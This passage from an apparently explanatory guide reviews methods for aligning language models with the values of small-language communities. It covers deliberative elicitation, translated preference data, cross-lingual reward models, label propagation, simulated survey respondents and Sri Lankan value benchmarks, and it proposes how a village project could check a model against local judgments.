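*The Icelandic Approach* (Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, 2024) says the training round was meant to estimate how much work a small language would need. Iceland has since given OpenAI more than four billion words of good Icelandic text, which went into GPT-4 Turbo and later models, so nobody can tell how much of the later improvement came from the volunteers' choices. In 2024, the country was also preparing a campaign to ask the public what counts as toxic or biased in Icelandic, which would come closer to collecting value judgments than correcting GPT-4's grammar did.

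### Talking it over or answering alone

People in the Basque Country made their choices alone at a screen, while the American focus groups held discussions. Discussion is slower, but it can reveal what people mean by their words. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) combined private answers with discussion to find out what people wanted from a chatbot that teaches history to secondary school students. The participants were 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India, all proficient in English.

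The participants first talked to the chatbot about whatever history they liked. They then labelled its replies in their own words, without a list of values to choose from. For one reply about Thanksgiving, the students' labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", so counting the labels would have made them seem to agree, but the Indian group was mostly concerned with religion and colonial rule, and the students with race and culture.

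Next, six of the students met in person and 12 of the Indian participants met online. Each person privately chose the three qualities that mattered most, explained them to the others, and helped write the group's shared list. Afterwards, each person privately ranked the qualities again and rated their agreement with the group's definitions. The students listed six qualities and the Indian group listed 11. One of the 11 was the school of thought behind an answer, which teachers could change so that their students explore different interpretations.

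In the discussion, participants gave reasons that labels alone would not have recorded. One had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and only later heard of earlier printing in Korea and China. Another thought that an American student who asks about "the first President" obviously means George Washington, but that a question about the invention of printing needs an answer that covers more than the West. A developer could use these two examples to work out when the chatbot should assume a local point of view.

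It is less clear whether discussion changed people's minds. The students thought it had helped them agree. The Indian participants were divided; some blamed the lack of time, while others admitted they had been inflexible. Soni and colleagues collected rankings before and after the discussion but give no figures for how much the rankings changed. The main text of *STELA* doesn't give figures for its two sets of ratings either.

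Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway. Someone who changes an answer after a discussion may have heard a good argument, gone along with the others, or never had a firm opinion. A small project could separate the last possibility from the other two. Suppose six consultants each judge 20 stories alone, discuss ten of them chosen at random, and judge all 20 alone again a week later. If they change 30% of their answers on the stories they discussed and 10% on the others, the discussion probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points. The linguist could then ask each person privately why they had changed their mind, to help distinguish persuasion ("I hadn't thought of the neighbours") from conformity ("everyone else said so").

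Conformity is a serious risk in group discussions. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, argue that focus groups favour people who take part often or talk loudest. Soni and colleagues warn that discussions can reproduce the inequalities of the society around them, and suggest smaller sessions for people who might otherwise stay silent. STELA had some protection against this. Participants could be seen on video, but the researchers and moderator knew them only by two letters of their choice, and each participant gave the second rating privately. A village discussion can't offer this kind of distance, because the participants will meet again the next day.

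Private answers have weaknesses too, because someone who answers alone may misunderstand the question, overlook something a neighbour would have mentioned, or feel that they are taking a test. In India, the raters became more willing to criticise the chatbots once they understood that nobody was grading their answers. Recording their explanations is a useful compromise, since it lets them give reasons without an audience. A project could play the explanations to the group later, in someone else's voice and with the speaker's permission, so that people discuss the argument without knowing whose it is.

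### What a few hundred speakers could copy

Some of these designs need many participants. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public in decisions about AI, and required at least 500 participants in each experiment. That would be more than half of all Seri speakers. Moats and Ganguly criticise the assumptions that participation has to work at a large scale and that its purpose is to extract abstract principles everyone agrees on. Most of the teams used some version of the Polis method, but one, from the University of Washington, collected cases instead of principles. Cases suit a small community better, because six people can discuss Mara's inheritance in detail without first agreeing on a general rule about elders.

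A village could find 11 people for a discussion like those in STELA, but would have more trouble preparing for it. STELA required a model that could write believable conversations, and moderators who understood both language models and group discussion. Where no model writes the language well, the linguist and a consultant would have to write the conversations by hand. The moderator should be a speaker of the language, and might need help from someone who can answer questions about AI.

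Translation could also distort the rules. The American participants spoke English, so the researchers could draft rules directly from what they said. In a village, drafting rules in English would mean translating people's objections first, and "it shamed him" could become "it was impolite". The project should write the rules in the local language first and read them back to the people who suggested them. With 11 participants this would take an afternoon, and it would test the wording better than asking outside experts whether it seems faithful.

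The village could then try its rules without waiting for a company to train a new model, since an existing model can apply them while it answers, as in the Collective Intelligence Project's chatbots. This would work only if the model understood the language well enough, and none of these projects tested village rules in a language that models handle badly. But people could ask Mara's question with and without the rules, compare the answers, and rewrite any rule that made the advice worse.

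## Can models make up for missing judgments?

A village that has written rules for an assistant may still have only a few hundred judgments, while the Community Alignment dataset contains more than 230,000. Developers have tried to fill such gaps with judgments made elsewhere or produced by a model. Each of the four main methods relies on an assumption about people's values.

| Method | What people supply | What it assumes |
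|---|---|---|
| Translate preference data | Comparisons in a large language | Speakers of both languages would choose the same answers |
| Transfer a reward model | Comparisons in a large language | The same, and the model can read the small language |
| Spread a few local labels | A few hundred local comparisons | The same preferences apply to the answers nobody judged |
| Simulate community members | Descriptions of people | A model can predict opinions from age, education and similar facts |

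### Translated preferences

In the simplest version, a developer machine-translates English prompts and answers and keeps the original labels. If English-speaking annotators preferred the blunt reply to Mara, the new dataset records the same preference in the village's language, although nobody there has seen either reply. Machine translation also produces stilted wording, which a model can learn to copy.

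Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, found a way around the stilted wording. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. One model answered in English, and a program translated its answers. A stronger multilingual model answered directly in each language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower than the direct one 91% of the time, so training on these pairs steered a model away from text that sounded translated.

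The researchers used the data to train Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model. Across 23 languages, the best version won 54.4% of comparisons with the original model and tied some of the rest. Training also helped in languages missing from the preference data. After training on five languages, the win rate in the other 18 was up to 54.9%, compared with 46.3% after training on English alone. Earlier attempts at multilingual preference training had given poor results, so this was an advance in 2024.

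But the study used GPT-4 Turbo, rather than speakers of these languages, to judge answers to 200 test questions chosen to avoid cultural and geographical references. The reward model that ranked the training data agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of a sample, so the two models probably shared many preferences. The study therefore shows that training improved answers by a standard common to both models, but it doesn't show that Turkish or Vietnamese speakers hold that standard.

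### A reward model that couldn't read Bodo

A developer can also skip translation and use a reward model trained mainly on English comparisons to score answers in another language. This can work if the underlying language model has learned enough of that language to capture what an answer means. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India.

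In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The reward model scored a safe answer above an unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it gave the unsafe answer −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 1.19 predicts that people would choose the unsafe answer about 77% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to help users hotwire cars when they ask in Bodo, but not in English or Hindi.

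On 700 test items per language from a safety dataset, the reward model was often no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Ghosal and colleagues then gave the model few-shot examples, which are labelled examples placed before the item it has to score.

| Language | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with RELIC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% |
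| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% |

The choice of examples matters. On another dataset, picking the examples most similar to a Santali item reduced accuracy from 61.0% to 54.7%. RELIC instead trains a search program to find examples that help the reward model tell good answers from bad ones. It works in three steps:

1. The program compares texts numerically to find related languages with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali.
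2. For each labelled item in the small language, it retrieves 25 good and 25 bad examples from a related language and tries all 625 pairs in front of the item. The best pair is the one that most raises the score of a good answer or lowers the score of a bad one. The search program learns to rank that pair first.
3. When a new item arrives, the program supplies up to eight examples, and the reward model scores the answer. The reward model itself doesn't change.

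The method needs 1,000 labelled items in the small language, but each can be a single answer marked good or bad, so Ana's "acceptable" and "wrong" cards would work. Marking single answers is easier than collecting comparisons, though 1,000 of them is still a lot of work for six consultants.

The experiment used labels from English datasets. A program translated the questions and answers, and people reviewed the translations, but the original labels still determined which answer counted as correct. The gains therefore show that the reward model got better at recognising in Bodo what it could already recognise in English. That is useful for hotwiring, where Bodo speakers probably want the same answer as everybody else. But if Bodo speakers disagreed with the English labels about Mara's uncle, a reward model that agreed with the speakers would score lower.

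### Spreading a few hundred labels

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, August 2026) describes a method in which local preferences play a larger part. Community members first compare up to 500 pairs of answers. A language model then processes each answer, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They use these to train a linear probe, a formula that weights the numbers and adds them up to predict whether people would choose the answer. The probe then labels about 50,000 pairs that nobody has judged, and the developer trains a model on them as usual.

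Spreading 500 human labels gave better results than training directly on the same 500 for four of the five models tested. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to catch up. A different training method, less sensitive to wrong labels, sometimes matched or beat training on 50,000 human labels. Even the smaller of these gains would be valuable to a community that can manage only a few hundred comparisons.

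The probe's accuracy varied with the data:

| Data | What the probe predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH, in English | Which answer people chose | 58–62% |
| OpenAssistant, in seven widely spoken languages | Which answer people chose | 65–69% |
| AfriSenti, most African languages | Sentiment of a text | Over 70%, and up to 84% for Mozambican Portuguese |
| AfriSenti, Amharic | Sentiment of a text | 58–60% |

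The African figures, though encouraging, are for classifying text as positive or negative, not for predicting which answer people prefer. The HH figure is better than it looks, because the annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. Even so, at 60% accuracy, 20,000 of the 50,000 new labels would be wrong.

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random, but errors that all lean the same way do more harm. If most of the 500 comparisons came from Ana's relatives, the probe would apply one family's opinions to the whole dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif warn of this risk when the first labels come only from a community's most accessible or vocal members.

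Galatolo and Beloucif also found a reason not to let an ordinary chatbot choose on a community's behalf. In models that had only learned to continue text, the activations for chosen and rejected answers formed groups with different centres. Further training on standard preferences usually moved these centres further apart. But for the preferences of PRISM participants grouped by location and age, the same kind of training shrank or removed the gap. They conclude that a model aligned to one set of preferences may be a poor judge of another. A project could therefore get better results by training its probe on a model that hasn't yet been trained on a company's preferences.

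The evidence for this is still thin. To test the full method on one group, the researchers took 500 labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24 and extended them to PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. They then compared the resulting model with one trained on all the group's labels. In six of eight tests, the first model's answers were closer to those the group had originally favoured. The researchers measured closeness by text similarity, and no young Africans judged the new answers. "Young people in Africa" is also far too broad a category to represent a village.

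### Simulated villagers

The cheapest substitute uses no local judgments. A developer describes a person by age, sex, education and location, then asks a model how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated survey. The same method can produce preference data if the developer asks the model which reply to Mara a 60-year-old farmer would choose.

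Models appear to match some survey answers well. *Emulating Public Opinion* (Verelst, 2025) compared 189,696 simulated profiles with a Chilean survey and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust. Accuracy varied much more across other questions, and the match was best for people aged 45 to 59.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared such simulations with a much simpler method, a table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On questions about values from 63 countries, all four models they tested were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of baseline. The larger models had the same problems as the smallest.

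The models also exaggerated how much a person's background determines their opinions. In the United States, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. A simulated village might split almost entirely by age, with elders siding with Mara's uncle and young people with Mara. Ana's real answers depended on who was listening, which a list of her characteristics would not reveal.

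*Population Fidelity* (2026) cites studies that found what seems to be the opposite problem. Models flattened the views of smaller countries and groups, and the errors varied arbitrarily from one model to another. Both problems can occur together, because a model can exaggerate the differences between two groups while understating the differences within each group.

Researchers could run these tests because they had real surveys to compare with the simulations. Chen and colleagues' table also needs real answers, and most villages have none. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), earlier researchers made simulations more faithful by adding survey answers or interviews from real respondents. This helps where such data exist, but it can't replace the first round of interviews. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with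 Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns against using these simulations in place of public consultation or participatory research.

*PLURAL* (2026) relies less on models, because it starts with people's real survey answers. Its pipeline turned the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 preference records, or roughly 250 per person. These people held the opinions they reported, but they never saw the chatbot answers that the dataset records as their preferences. For example, someone who says in a survey that respect for parents is important could still want Mara to read the paper aloud.

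### Better Sinhala or Sri Lankan values?

A model can become fluent in a language without becoming any closer to its speakers' values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six general ones. Part of the test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differed, so a model couldn't do well by giving answers popular in both countries. The Indian models were no closer to Indian views than the general models, and an average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of them.

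The researchers also had 115 Indian participants write short texts, such as an essay about a favourite festival, with suggestions from a model. Both kinds of model introduced Westernised or exoticised writing. The models are now old, but choosing questions on which the two populations disagree is still a good way to separate values from fluency.

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models Sri Lankan values directly. They first surveyed 205 people online, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, about 51 possible values, and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed.

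Surprisingly, the rejected values included peace, which only 32% endorsed, democracy (11%) and opposition to corruption (8%). Muthugala and colleagues caution against using these low figures to measure how much people care about these values. In a pilot, respondents rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more when a question described a situation. The wording of a few questions may therefore have determined which values the models would learn.

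GPT-5-Mini then matched 46,717 news stories to the 40 values and turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supported a value. Google Translate put them into Sinhala. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the matched stories and 100 of the scenarios. Their agreement was between 0.75 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the labels usually made sense, but the annotators saw fewer than one in a thousand scenarios. The scenarios also left out conflicts between values, because every explanation had to show support for a value.

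People had a larger role in creating the 1,000 test questions. The team adapted 491 from an existing set of Sinhala questions on subjects such as civics and generated the other 509. Sri Lankan students from different ethnic groups validated all 1,000. Each question has two statements, and the possible answers are that the first, the second, both or neither can be justified.

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Sinhala | Unusable answers |
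|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, before training | 72.9% | 49.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, fully retrained | 92.5% | 80.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 72.6% | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, partly retrained | 73.6% | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, before training | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0.1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, partly retrained | 73.0% | 40.8% | 0.1% |

Both Qwen models improved in Sinhala, but Aya Expanse got much worse, and its overall accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.9%. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse needed different training settings. They also point out that the models were trained to write explanations but tested on picking labels. Among the retrained models, Aya Expanse wrote the best English explanations, so it had learned something that the test didn't measure.

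The improvement in Qwen doesn't show how much the models learned about Sri Lankan values. Before training, the 4B model gave so many unusable answers that its overall accuracy was 61.0%. If it had been as accurate on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 75%, more than half the way to the 86.3% it scored after training. The training data also included 50,000 general Sinhala examples, which would help the models read the questions. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, scored 95.5% in Sinhala.

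One test question is whether to keep one's emotional balance by cutting off everyone with disagreeable ideas or by respecting other people's opinions and staying calm under criticism. A model from almost anywhere could answer that if it could read Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 40 values are widely shared, but say the test measures whether models can apply them in Sri Lankan settings. They have not yet produced training data or test questions in Tamil.

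### One system for three countries

The Sri Lankan questions became part of a competition that ran from May to August 2026. PlurVA-LLM's *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka* asked each team to build a single system that could match human judgments from all three countries. Teams received 20% of the questions with answers, and the organisers kept the other 80% for testing. They averaged the three countries' scores with equal weight, so the larger Chinese dataset couldn't dominate the result.

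*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, September 2026) describes an entry built on Llama 3.1 8B. The entry got 78.5% of the Chinese questions right, 71.5% of the Indonesian and 91.6% of the Sri Lankan.

The Indonesian result suggests that projects with few annotators can benefit from keeping disagreement in their training data. Five people had answered each question. Training on only the most popular answer gave 65.1% accuracy, while training on all five votes gave 68.9%, even though the competition gave no credit for predicting minority answers.

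In about a fifth of the 366 Indonesian training questions, two answers tied for first place, so neither had more than two of the five votes. One of these questions concerns an illegal parking attendant who asks a customer for money. The tied answers were to offer half and to refuse and report the attendant. The competition accepted either, so a system could get full marks without showing that people were divided.

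Kotalawala and Jayatilleke raised the Sri Lankan score from 89.0% to 91.6% by changing how confident the model had to be before the system accepted a statement. The model stayed the same, so the gain came from better use of its answers, not from new knowledge of Sri Lankan values. They used all the labelled questions for training and had no separate validation set, so some of their choices may work better on this test than on new questions.

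### Why a check needs new local judgments

A model can do well in all these tests even if no villager prefers its answers. In the translation study, one model ranked the training data and another judged the results. RELIC's answer key came from English datasets. Galatolo and Beloucif relied mostly on an LLM judge, although four people recruited on their campus confirmed the general pattern. If the substitute and the test rest on the same mistaken assumption about the village, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned the mistake more thoroughly.

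A check therefore needs questions that played no part in training, and answers from people in the community. At least some of the questions should concern matters on which locals and outsiders are likely to disagree. A linguist could show villagers the gentle and blunt replies to Mara, after a consultant has corrected the grammar of both, and compare their choice with the model's choices in English and in the local language:

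| Villagers choose | Model chooses in English | Model chooses in the local language | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Gentle | Blunt | The model can't read the language well enough |
| Gentle | Blunt | Blunt | The model reads both but favours different values |
| Gentle | Gentle | Gentle | No problem on this question |
| Gentle | Blunt | Gentle | It may have guessed, or its preferences may vary with the language |

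One question could mislead, so the linguist would compare the model's answers with the villagers' across many. If the model matched villagers on 80 of 100 questions, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. A perfect score isn't a fair target, because villagers disagree with each other. The linguist can ask a second group of villagers the same questions and see how often they match the first. If they match 82% of the time, a model that matches 80% does about as well as the second group.

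### Models draft, people judge

A model is most useful for work that doesn't depend on knowing what people in the village think. It can draft twenty versions of Mara's story, changing the speaker or the audience each time, and write several replies that differ in more than wording. Consultants then correct the language and throw out anything that couldn't happen in the village. They should also write some stories from scratch, because a model's drafts may never include the dispute that worries people most. If no model writes the language well, one can draft in a shared language for consultants to retell in their own.

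A model can also help choose which pairs to show people, as in active learning, as long as the project picks some pairs at random. It can do a first round of ranking too, as the Samiksha team suggested. But people should make the judgments that the project treats as ground truth, and they should make them before seeing the model's choice, because a consultant may agree with it out of politeness.

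Suppose six consultants can each give 100 judgments. At six an hour, the pace of Ana's sessions, this would take each consultant about 17 hours, within the 20 hours recommended for elicitation. Four could supply 400 comparisons, which a probe would use to label other pairs. The other two could judge 100 of those newly labeled pairs and another 100 that the project keeps for the final test.

If the two consultants often disagree with the probe, the project should find out why before it trains a model. The probe may be inaccurate, or it may have correctly learned preferences that the first four people hold and the other two don't. The linguist can tell which by asking the first four to judge some of the same pairs. If they agree with the probe, collecting more of their judgments won't help, and the linguist needs to talk to more of their neighbours.
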